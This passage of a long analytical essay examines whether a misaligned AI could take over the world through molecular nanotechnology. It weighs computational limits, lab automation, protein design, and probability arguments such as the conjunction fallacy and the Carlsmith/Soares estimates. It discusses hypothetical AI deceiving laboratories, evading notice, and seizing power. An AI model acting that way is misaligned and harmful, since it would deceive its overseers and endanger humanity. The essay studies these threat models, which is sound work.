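Experimenters learn many such facts only by doing experiments. The Nottingham team found out how hard it was to restore a microscope tip on diamond when it tried. In a letter that titotal quotes, Moriarty says he has lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip when he meant to push it across a surface. titotal adds that no AI could deduce from theory that a careless colleague has been contaminating the samples.

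The essay on computation applies all this to the takeover story, in which the AI would have to model people well enough to fool the laboratories, proteins well enough to build a first nanofactory, that factory well enough to make a second and then a weapon, and finally the atmosphere and the human body well enough to kill nearly everyone. titotal asked whether the AI could do each of these within the first few tries and with almost no experiments. Fooling a laboratory looked easy, but titotal was more than 99 per cent confident that at least one of the steps would be impractical to calculate.

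Failing that test wouldn't make the plan impossible, but the AI would have to experiment, which would slow it down, lead to mistakes and give people chances to notice. titotal thought this was good news, because investigators could watch for such experiments.

The 99 per cent figure is a guess, as titotal said. The test is fair for a story in which the AI has a week, but it would be too strict for an AI with several years and a laboratory.

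### Does the prediction have to be exact?

Engineers rarely need exact answers. titotal explains that researchers looking for a new material often run a quick, rough calculation on thousands of candidates, throw out 90 per cent, run a better calculation on the rest, and make only the few that pass. An AI could do the same with molecular tools, and errors in its calculations would lead to some wasted attempts.

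An advanced AI could also choose designs that are easy to predict, as Drexler proposed for proteins in 1981. CBN's hydrogen tool is a good example, because the calculated drop in energy was many times the likely error and the tool nearly always removed a single atom. An AI that used only reactions with margins that large could rely on its calculations much more. But it would have fewer reactions to choose from, and Smalley doubted that there were enough even without this restriction.

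The most common reply was about proteins. Finding the best fold for a protein is NP-hard in simplified models, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the chains get longer. AlphaFold 2 still learned to predict the structures of most natural proteins, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases and most natural proteins are not among them. So the large amount of computation needed for exact quantum calculation doesn't prove that an AI couldn't find a good shortcut.

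The company founder answered that AlphaFold could learn from protein structures that researchers had spent decades measuring in the laboratory. The public database now holds hundreds of thousands of these structures, and nothing like it exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI could invent many shortcuts that fit the few published results, some of which are probably wrong, but it would have no way to tell which shortcuts would work.

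Recent work on proteins gives this argument some support. *Is Retrieval All You Need?* (2026) describes a method that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target by looking up similar structures in the database. Every design passed a computer check for the target with the closest match, but only 25 per cent passed for the target with the most distant match. The researchers tried only five targets, all well studied. They also point out that AI methods that generate new structures rely less on close matches, but succeed less often and less predictably.

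But the founder overstated the shortage of data. Chemists have more accurate methods than DFT, but the computing these need grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so a system ten times larger takes ten million times as much. Chemists routinely run them on molecules of ten or twenty atoms to check DFT, although the founder thought they were useless for anything bigger than helium. An AI could use them to generate a great deal of reliable training data for the few atoms where a bond forms. It would have more trouble with the surface around them, where atoms can rearrange in ways that calculations on only a few atoms miss.

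Other commenters thought an AI might learn more from the existing data than people have, by finding patterns too complex for a human to see. The founder replied that there was little left to learn from it.

### How many experiments would a superintelligence need?

A commenter on the essay about computation imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, spending a billion years thinking about how to design molecular nanotechnology. They would have the resources a scheming AI might have, which the commenter put at 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and no interesting experiments. The commenter gave them about a 40 per cent chance of producing a design that works, and thought a superintelligence could do better.

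The founder answered "No, absolutely not," arguing that you could think for a billion years and still not know how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The other commenter replied that the same team, given only the books of 1900 and plenty of video, could probably have reinvented aeroplanes and perhaps rockets without a test flight. The founder called this hindsight, because we already know those inventions work.

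Both comparisons are lopsided. Nothing you know about the world bears on my fingers, whereas known physics determines how two molecules react. The team would also have enough computing for small problems, since titotal's one-minute calculation takes fewer than about 10<sup>15</sup> operations and the budget would cover at least a quadrillion of them. But the tip in a particular microscope is much more like the fingers, so long thought could produce very good designs and still leave the team unsure how to make the first one.

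The commenter who gave the 40 per cent estimate thought the question mattered little, because weaker AIs would make humans obsolete before anyone built a superintelligence that powerful. Ben Snodin, who keeps a collection of resources on extreme risks from nanotechnology, made a related point in a comment on the "diamondoid bacteria" essay. Because the technology looks very hard to develop, he expected it to arrive relatively late, when AI was already transforming the world, though that could still be soon in calendar time.

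The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought titotal had asked the wrong question. He accepted that ordinary human science probably wouldn't get there within our lifetimes. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, and he and titotal compared estimates:

| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
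| Something self-copying and better than existing life is possible in some material | about 95% | above 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build it within a few years | about 50% | probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal differ on the second row. Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive than life, while titotal had no idea how much better than bacteria such a machine could be. Another commenter, Muireall, warned that giving up stiff materials would lose much of the advantage, because softer machines would depend on drifting molecules and constant repair, as cells do. Kokotajlo put the chance that the result would be a diamond-like nanofactory at only about 5 per cent.

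They disagreed most about the laboratory. titotal argued that if the AI hires people to do its experiments, it can move only at their pace, and if it wants to do without them, it must first build an automated laboratory, which takes people and probably several years. Kokotajlo answered that people who only carry out the AI's instructions could work much faster than people who also have to decide what to do. He thought the superintelligences could build their laboratory in a year or two with an obedient nation to help.

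He also said that he wasn't assuming secrecy. titotal replied that somebody in the obedient nation would talk, and that an AI with enough control to prevent that would hardly need nanotechnology.

Laboratory work limits how much time faster thinking can save. If only a tenth of titotal's 60 years is physical work that faster thinking can't speed up, an AI that thinks infinitely fast would still need six years. To finish sooner, it would have to do fewer experiments, run them faster or run many at once, and there is now some evidence on all three.

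### Designed proteins in the laboratory

AI has made the most progress with the first stage of Yudkowsky's story. According to *ProtDBench* (2026), earlier methods for designing binders had such low success rates that researchers had to screen huge numbers of designs. They then usually had to improve the successful ones through further rounds of laboratory work before they bound the target tightly.

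Newer methods often skip the extra rounds. *SeedProteo* (2025) reports high success rates against two medically important targets, with some designs binding at picomolar concentrations (trillionths of a mole per litre). *ProteoCraft* (2026) describes the design of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against a receptor on human cells. Nine could be produced well enough to test, and four of them bound to the receptor.

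Success rates are lower for harder targets. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an AI agent planned the shapes of binders for a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. All 30 designs from an earlier project had failed on this target. Of the 89 new designs tested, six (6.7 per cent) bound reasonably well. That looks like an advance, although a method with the same success rate would still have about a one in eight chance of failing 30 times in a row.

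These rates are very good for drug research, but they are far too low for a story in which every part must work the first time. Suppose a first molecular machine needed 20 different designed parts (an invented number) and each had a 44 per cent chance of working. All 20 would work first time less than once in ten million tries. If the AI could test nine versions of each part in a single round and keep the best, it would get a full working set about 90 per cent of the time. But it would need someone to run the tests and send back the results, and the helper in Yudkowsky's story only mixes the proteins together.

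A binder also only has to stick to something, while a ribosome-like machine has to move, follow instructions and release its products, with its parts working together. None of these studies attempted such a machine.

### Laboratories that run themselves

In 2023 titotal expected AI to bring modest gains over the next decade or so, such as quicker coding and a few more papers per project. Progress on the computing side has been faster. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that carries out complex simulations from start to finish. This saves experts time, but each simulation still needs as much computation as the physics requires.

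Automated laboratories have advanced too. AZoM's *Autonomous System Creates Tailored Polymers Using Inverse Design* describes Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne. Researchers choose the property they want in a plastic, then AI models collect data from published papers and predict a recipe. Robots make the material, measure it and feed the result into the next prediction. The researchers say this takes far fewer experiments than trial and error.

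A team led by Shanxi University in China built a robot that stacks sheets of material one atom thick, a job that used to require great manual skill. According to Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures*, the robot made about 100 stacks in roughly 200 hours. In a separate set of 44 attempts at a particularly delicate stack, 16 devices reached testing and nine became superconducting.

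One half of titotal's dilemma is now weaker, because an AI might be able to use an existing automated laboratory instead of building one. But each of these laboratories was built for a narrow task and still depends on supplies. For example, laboratories around the world that make the delicate stacks get their purest boron nitride crystals from a single institute in Japan.

### Thirty-seven molecules in 25 hours

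The closest test of AI as a builder comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, used AI to control a scanning tunnelling microscope. It arranged carbon monoxide molecules on copper at 9.7 kelvin by repeating these steps:

1. The microscope takes an image, and a neural network finds the molecules in it.
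2. A program assigns a molecule to each target position, keeping the total distance short.
3. The tip moves down close to one molecule and drags it towards its target. A second AI model chooses the voltage, the current and the speed.
4. The microscope takes another image, and the model receives a score. The score rises towards 10 as the molecule gets closer and jumps to 100 when it arrives.

The model learned from these scores which settings worked, a method called reinforcement learning. It first learned from records of randomly chosen settings, because each real attempt was slow, and kept learning during construction.

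The system placed 37 molecules in a pattern that makes the electrons in the copper behave like those in graphene. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that this took 25 hours and about 900 operations, each lasting roughly a minute. The article also says that the system ran for more than 25 hours without an operator, but Narasimha and colleagues call the process semi-automated, because the tip sometimes changed shape and a person had to repair it. They also had to retrain the model when they fitted a new tip.

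The molecules only slid across the metal, so this wasn't mechanosynthesis. AI has started to control reactions as well. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites a paper from the same year in which deep learning drove reactions at individually chosen bonds in molecules on gold.

The Oak Ridge system needed about 24 operations per molecule. A perfect AI using the same instrument would need only one, and would finish the pattern in 37 minutes instead of 25 hours. More intelligence couldn't shorten that further, because each operation would still take a minute.

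A billion placements would take about 1,900 years at one a minute, or about 77,000 years at the rate the system actually achieved. A billion carbon atoms make a cube of diamond less than 0.2 micrometres across, smaller than most bacteria.

### Designing quickly and building quickly

A different instrument, the electron beam, can be much faster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms* describes how a team there and at MIT used one to push columns of atoms to new positions inside a crystal. The team made more than 40,000 such changes in about 40 minutes, at room temperature. At that rate, a billion would take less than two years. But the beam rearranges an existing crystal, and nobody has used it to build a separate molecule or machine part.

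The other way to go faster is to work in parallel. A million probes, each placing one atom a minute, would place a billion atoms in 17 hours. Making anything large enough to see would still require machines that copy themselves.

That limits what the figure of 1,900 years can prove. The slow instruments would only have to build the first self-copying machine, and its copies would do the rest at their own speed. If the first machine had four million atoms, like Drexler's arm, one perfect probe would take nearly eight years to build it. A thousand probes would take about three days, if they could work on it together. A real assembler would need many more parts than an arm. An AI that wanted to hurry would therefore work on a large array of probes or a much smaller first machine. Nobody has designed either, and an AI that designed faster than people would help with both. The array would also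 be large, cold, expensive and hard to hide.

The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario avoids probes by starting with proteins, which chemical reactions can make in parallel. A millionth of a gram of made-to-order DNA contains about a trillion copies of a short gene, and cells can use those to make protein overnight. The AI would have its trillion machines almost at once, but they would be soft. It would still have to get from them to machines that build with stiff materials, and it has no database to learn from or working example to copy for that step.

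## What probability theory says about long chains of events

The AI in Yudkowsky's story has to do several hard things in a row, from designing proteins to spreading its machines around the world unnoticed. The story comes true only if every step happens, so a critic can find each step fairly plausible and still find the whole story very improbable.

Yudkowsky himself wrote one of the clearest statements of this objection in *Burdensome Details* (2007), a year before the story appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argues that people should feel every detail in a forecast as a burden. By the conjunction rule, an extra detail can never raise a forecast's probability and nearly always lowers it, even when it makes the forecast sound more convincing. He therefore tells readers to ask of each detail separately, "How do we know this detail?" Good evidence for one detail doesn't support the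 others, even if the forecaster presents them all as one story.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a forecaster describes a slide into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an international agreement. Yudkowsky asks how the forecaster knows it will be China.

By the standard of the 2007 essay, his own story needs separate evidence for each of its claims: that the AI will start with proteins, that it will order them from commercial laboratories, that the final machines will resemble diamond, and that everyone will die at the same moment.

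### Multiplying the steps

The chain rule of probability gives the size of the burden. For a story with steps A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub>,

P(all steps) = P(A<sub>1</sub>) × P(A<sub>2</sub> | A<sub>1</sub>) × P(A<sub>3</sub> | A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>) × …

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each step after the first gets the probability it would have if all the earlier steps had already happened.

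If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give about 35 per cent. For a ten-step story to have an even chance of coming true, each step must have a probability of about 93 per cent.

Yudkowsky prefers to add the "absurdities" of claims rather than multiply their probabilities. A claim's absurdity is the negative logarithm of its probability. A claim with an even chance has an absurdity of 1 bit and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has 4 bits, so the two together have 5 bits, or a 1 in 32 chance. The two methods are equivalent, but adding makes it harder to forget that a likely detail never cancels out an unlikely one.

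Modest doubts about individual steps add up quickly on either method. titotal was more than 99 per cent confident that at least one step in the takeover story would be impractical to calculate. If the story has five such steps, someone who gives each a 40 per cent chance of being practical to calculate will reach about the same figure.

### What one example can prove

All this limits the probability of the story. It doesn't limit the probability of the outcome, because the outcome can come about in other ways:

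P(outcome) = P(outcome by this route) + P(outcome by any other route)

A homeowner who imagines a burglar climbing through the bathroom window on a Tuesday night is probably wrong about the window and the day, but the house may still get burgled. The chance of that specific burglary is a lower bound on the chance of any burglary, so the overall chance could be high even if the specific one is very unlikely.

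A reader called Richard commented under Yudkowsky's essay that people who tell detailed stories about the future usually mean that something like the story will happen. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than an abstract warning would. He added that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

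Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, noticed that a detailed story can also give people a good reason to change their minds. Someone who hears of a route they had never thought of, and finds it plausible, should raise their estimate of the outcome's probability. They still can't rate the story as more likely than the outcome, so both estimates have to go up.

The lower bound here is on the probability of a takeover, whereas Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model" was about what a superintelligence could do. If the machines in the story can't work, that route to takeover has a probability of zero, so the lower bound is also zero. The story then gives no reason either to expect a takeover or to rule one out.

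### Several routes to the same outcome

Defenders of the story often reply with a disjunctive argument, in which any one of several routes to takeover would be enough. Kaj Sotala, who has made this case at the greatest length, complains in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that most discussion has centred on a single scenario, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world.

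Adding routes can raise the total a great deal, but the amount depends on how the routes are related. Take four routes with a 20 per cent chance each:

| How the four routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| At most one of them can work | 80% |
| Each works or fails independently of the others | 59% |
| They all work or all fail together | 20% |

The middle figure is calculated from the chance that all four routes fail, which is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 per cent. In the last row, three of the four routes add nothing.

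Routes to an AI takeover are not independent, because they share premises. Whether the AI uses nanomachines, a virus or stolen weapons, somebody must first have built a very capable AI, it must be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), and people must have failed to stop it in time. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all of this is true, and that each of the four routes then has a two-thirds chance of working. Each route still has an overall chance of 20 per cent. But the chance that at least one works is now

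0.3 × (1 − (1/3)<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 0.296

or just under 30 per cent, half the figure for independent routes. A hundred more routes could not push it above 30.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula with this structure:

p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p<sub>2</sub> the chance that it then takes over. The other two numbers are for two ways in which a takeover could end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both terms contain p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>, so the total can't exceed that product. If p<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 and p<sub>2</sub> is 0.4, the chance of either outcome is at most 32 per cent, however dangerous a takeover would be.

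The cap also applies to the most pessimistic estimates. In his 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, put the chance of ruin above 90 per cent. He thinks most possible outcomes end in ruin. But if every route to ruin relies on the same few premises, the chance that all those premises are true must also be above 90 per cent for his estimate to hold, and listing more routes doesn't raise that chance.

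Some disjunctive arguments do support a shared premise. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. This makes the premise about capability more likely but does not change the probability of the premise about misalignment.

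Sotala's alternatives are of this kind too. In the abstract of the full chapter, Sotala lists ways an AI might become dangerously capable and ways it might gain autonomy. An AI presumably has to do both, so the stages form a chain, with alternatives within each stage. If a chain has three stages, and each stage has three independent options with a 30 per cent chance each, every stage has a 66 per cent chance of success and the whole chain has a 28 per cent chance. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models as simplifications, since real disasters mix "and" with "or".

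A long list of alternatives can also mislead. Twenty independent routes at 1 per cent each give a total of 18 per cent. If someone finds 1 per cent hard to distinguish from 5 per cent and writes 5, the total becomes 64 per cent. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this problem by not giving a total. They sort every way AI could kill nearly everyone into five classes, according to whether anyone intended the killing and who did, and point out that survival requires preventing all five, which they acknowledge is a tautology. The taxonomy shows what safety would involve, but a class can be included even if its probability is negligible.

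In these sums, how much the risk falls if molecular nanotechnology turns out to be impossible depends on how good the other routes are. With the 30 per cent premise and four good routes, removing nanotechnology lowers the total only slightly, from 29.6 to 28.9 per cent. But if the other three routes have only a 10 per cent chance each once the premise holds, removing nanotechnology cuts the total from 23 to 8 per cent.

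The reason nanotechnology failed also matters. If it failed because stiff molecular gears can't hold their shape, the odds that an AI could hack computers or manipulate people don't change. But if it failed because even a superintelligence can't design complicated physical things without years of experiments, a plan to engineer a new virus is also less likely to work.

### Nate Silver's six stages

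In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces his explanation that a 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage gives Trump a 2 per cent chance overall. The more precise figure is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6 per cent.

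Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many stages, underestimates the chance of each, and multiplies the estimates to get a misleadingly small probability. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman quotes the three mistakes that Yudkowsky thought usually caused it.

The most important mistake is to forget that each probability in the chain rule is conditional on the earlier events having happened. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages in Nate Silver's forecast for the Republican nomination. Silver's original figures gave him a 25 per cent chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent. A candidate who has survived that many stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his estimated chances of surviving the later ones should rise.

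An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in August Trump is equally likely to be a very strong candidate, with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 5 per cent chance. His chance of surviving any single stage, considered alone, is 50 per cent. But his chance of surviving all six is about 37 per cent, because a strong candidate usually gets through every stage. If he survives the first four, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of surviving the last two is 90 per cent.

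Yudkowsky added that knowing the rule isn't enough. People who only imagine a surprising success change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen.

Another mistake is reluctance to give high probabilities. Most people find 50 per cent a modest answer and 95 per cent an arrogant one, but giving 50 per cent to each of six stages produces a very bold forecast, with a total below 2 per cent. If Silver had put each stage at 70 per cent, his total would have been 12 per cent. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes him as later saying that 2 or 5 per cent was too low but that 10 or 15 would have been "entirely appropriate". A sceptic can exploit the same reluctance by listing more stages, which lowers the total further.

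The remaining mistake is to leave out alternative routes, which makes a stage look necessary when it isn't. Silver's last stage, for example, wasn't necessary because Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight at the convention. Yudkowsky didn't think this mistake had much effect on Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it in other cases.

One election can't prove that the method is bad, because events with a 2 per cent chance still happen one time in fifty. Trump's victory was about six times as likely under a 12 per cent forecast as under a 2 per cent one, which is decent but not conclusive evidence against the lower figure. Silver's explanation was also broader than Yudkowsky's. According to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016), he said that his early figures were educated guesses with no statistical model behind them, and that he had been too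 slow to change his mind. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13 per cent chance in January 2016.

### When multiplying is the right thing to do

Yudkowsky went too far when he concluded that people should give up this way of reasoning altogether, because the chain rule is a theorem. If a forecast really does depend on ten doubtful things, its probability is low, and a forecaster who is allowed to dismiss any attempt to multiply as a fallacy can protect any claim from criticism. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has estimated the risk from AI in stages, gives an example where multiplying is clearly appropriate: the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery.

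Yudkowsky had singled out one of Kaufman's own posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post estimated, step by step, the chance that cryonics would work for him. Kaufman replied that each of his figures was conditional on every earlier step having gone right, as a footnote explained. He had also considered another route, in which doctors revive the frozen body instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and thought it had less than a 0.1 per cent chance. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, so he wasn't looking for reasons to say no.

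This answers the first two points well. His motives don't show that his figures were right, and he admitted that an early version had so many kinds of "other" failure that they added up to 75 per cent. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes.

Kaufman's best evidence is that companies routinely estimate what share of people will complete every step toward a purchase, and they do much better by estimating each step than by guessing the total. Multiplying the success rates for CBN's four-step carbon pattern was sound for the same reason. Businesses and laboratories can base their estimates on past attempts, but there is no record of past AI takeovers, so the estimates for each step of a takeover are guesses. Multiplying them can still help expose a bad argument or locate a disagreement, but the total deserves much less trust.

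Yudkowsky's two warnings are therefore compatible. "Burdensome Details" is about the probability of a particular story, while the multiple-stage fallacy is about misjudging the probability of an outcome by treating one story as the only way to reach it. People could misuse the warnings by citing the first against others' forecasts and the second to defend their own.

### Carlsmith's six premises

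Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the most careful attempt to estimate AI risk as a chain of events, and Soares accused it of this fallacy. It uses six premises to estimate how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems are better than the best humans at some powerful task such as research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) responds to the first version of the report and includes Carlsmith's answers. Soares also gave quick figures of his own for the six premises, each figure assuming that the earlier premises are true.

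| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways nobody intended, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
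| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

Carlsmith called his figures unstable. With low and high estimates for each premise, his total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He treated 5 per cent as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He thought such scenarios might add a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

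Soares argued that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent resulted from the argument's form as a series of steps. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps a probability near 50 per cent, their total drifts towards 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, which is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures. By itself, that is weak evidence for Soares's claim, because many honest estimates would also fall in so wide a range, and Carlsmith didn't put every premise near 50 per cent.

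Soares's own figures are better evidence. He got 77 per cent from a three-premise version of the argument and 69 per cent from all six premises, even though he knew about the fallacy and was arguing against it. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent from both versions, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement isn't an independent check. He also thought that three premises was close to the minimum. The argument requires that AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail, and a reasonable person can doubt each of these separately.

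Soares also objected that, in Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, while survival requires only one of them to go right. He suggested that survival might instead require a combination of at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. If their probabilities were 50, 75 and 60 per cent (figures he offered only as an illustration), humanity would have a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

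Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three of Soares's conditions held, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. He is right, and defenders of takeover stories give their critics the same reply. The probability that a whole chain of conditions holds is only a lower bound on the probability of the outcome it leads to, whether that is survival or catastrophe. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would know only that the risk lies between 5 and 77.5 per cent. If there were a 20 per cent chance of surviving when at least one of the conditions failed, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5 to 38 per cent.

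Soares and Carlsmith came closest to agreement on the subject of correlation. Soares thought that if the first surprising stages of a forecast come true, an underlying cause probably makes the later ones likely too. Carlsmith agreed, and proposed making such causes into premises. If Trump's nomination depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he was, and then allow for the chance that he would win even if he wasn't. Carlsmith found it harder to name a cause that would link all six of his own premises. How hard the technical problem is, for instance, seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives. But he considered raising his probability for premise 5, since a world that has already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage may be unable to stop it.

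Most of the gap between 5 and 69 per cent comes from disagreements about what is likely to happen, not from the number of stages. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 5 with Soares's raises Carlsmith's total from 5 to 27 per cent. On premise 3, Soares expected developers under pressure to deploy systems even when the systems looked unsafe, while Carlsmith expected developers to have years of useful experience with weaker systems first. On premise 5, Soares doubted that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would often stop short of killing everyone. Breaking the argument into premises made it possible to locate these disagreements.

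Nanotechnology is relevant to premise 5, as one way an AI might get from serious damage to total control, though none of the six premises mentions it. Carlsmith told Soares that stories of sudden takeover are harder to tell without nanotechnology and biotechnology, but Soares thought there were plenty of other means. If ruling out nanotechnology halved the probability of premise 5 from 40 to 20 per cent, Carlsmith's original total would fall from 5 per cent to about 2.6. For anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled, the total would fall from about 10 per cent to 5.

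### Telling a necessary step from an illustration

A step is necessary if the conclusion doesn't follow without it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against routinely multiplying all risk factors together, because a zero for any one factor would make the whole risk zero. That result is correct only if the outcome can't happen without that factor. They also point out that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from one pathway, and that any claim about the overall risk must account for the other pathways and the weaknesses they share.

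A reader can sort the steps of a takeover story like this:

1. Assume that the step never happens, and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the step is necessary and its probability belongs in the multiplication.
2. If the conclusion does seem to follow, name what would replace the step, and ask what evidence there is for the replacement. "The AI would find another way" doesn't count until somebody gives at least one way that might work.
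3. Ask why the original step failed, and whether the same reason would also stop the replacement.

The answer depends on which conclusion the story is meant to support. Yudkowsky's broad conclusion is that a superintelligence could overpower humanity without relying on human infrastructure. The diamond and the mail-order laboratory are illustrations of this, since another strong material or a robotic laboratory might do instead. But the AI must have some way to act on the physical world at very large scale, and to kill everyone, it must also have goals that lead it to do so.

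Yudkowsky's narrower conclusion is that all this could take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. That timetable depends on a rapid step from proteins to far better machines, so a critic could refute it by showing that the step would take years. To refute the broad conclusion as well, the critic would have to show that people could use those years to stop the AI, and that the AI had no quicker route.

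## Experiments on how people judge detailed stories

Psychologists have often found that a well-chosen detail makes an event seem more likely to people, even though, by the chain rule of probability, every extra step in a takeover story should make the whole story seem less likely. They have also found that people give too little weight to possibilities nobody has mentioned. Readers could therefore be too impressed by the detail in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, or reject the story and then underestimate the risk of takeover by other means.

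### Linda and the invasion of Poland

The best-known experiments are by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 students in British Columbia. She was 31, single, clever and outspoken, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second. This breaks the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first.

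Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and tried to make it easier to spot. They changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and 57 per cent of a new group still rated the longer one more likely. When they asked people which statement they would rather bet on to win $10, 56 per cent picked the longer one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36 per cent of them still made the error.

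Doctors made this error even when judging medical cases. Hospital doctors read about a patient with blood clots in the lung and ranked her possible symptoms by probability. They tended to think partial paralysis together with shortness of breath was more probable than partial paralysis. Over five such problems, an average of 91 per cent broke the rule that a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. Another group of doctors were mostly surprised and dismayed when confronted with their own answers.

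The experiment closest to a takeover story took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The typical estimate (a geometric mean, which a few very high answers affect less than an ordinary average) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding an invasion more than tripled the estimate when it should have lowered it.

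Students made the same kind of error about natural disasters. One group estimated a 2.2 per cent chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated a 3.1 per cent chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood.

Yudkowsky used the Poland study in a post called *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn readers about futurists who add many details to their predictions. He pointed out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have compared the two and read the shorter one as a break without an invasion. But the forecasters might have estimated how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded, which is a different question.

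Tversky and Kahneman tested that possibility by asking students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question, and their average answer to it was 45 per cent. A new group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average was 59 per cent. The two averages would have been about the same if the first group had simply answered this "if" question instead. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the "if" question, which is easier, raises people's estimates but doesn't replace the question they were asked.

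### Judging by resemblance

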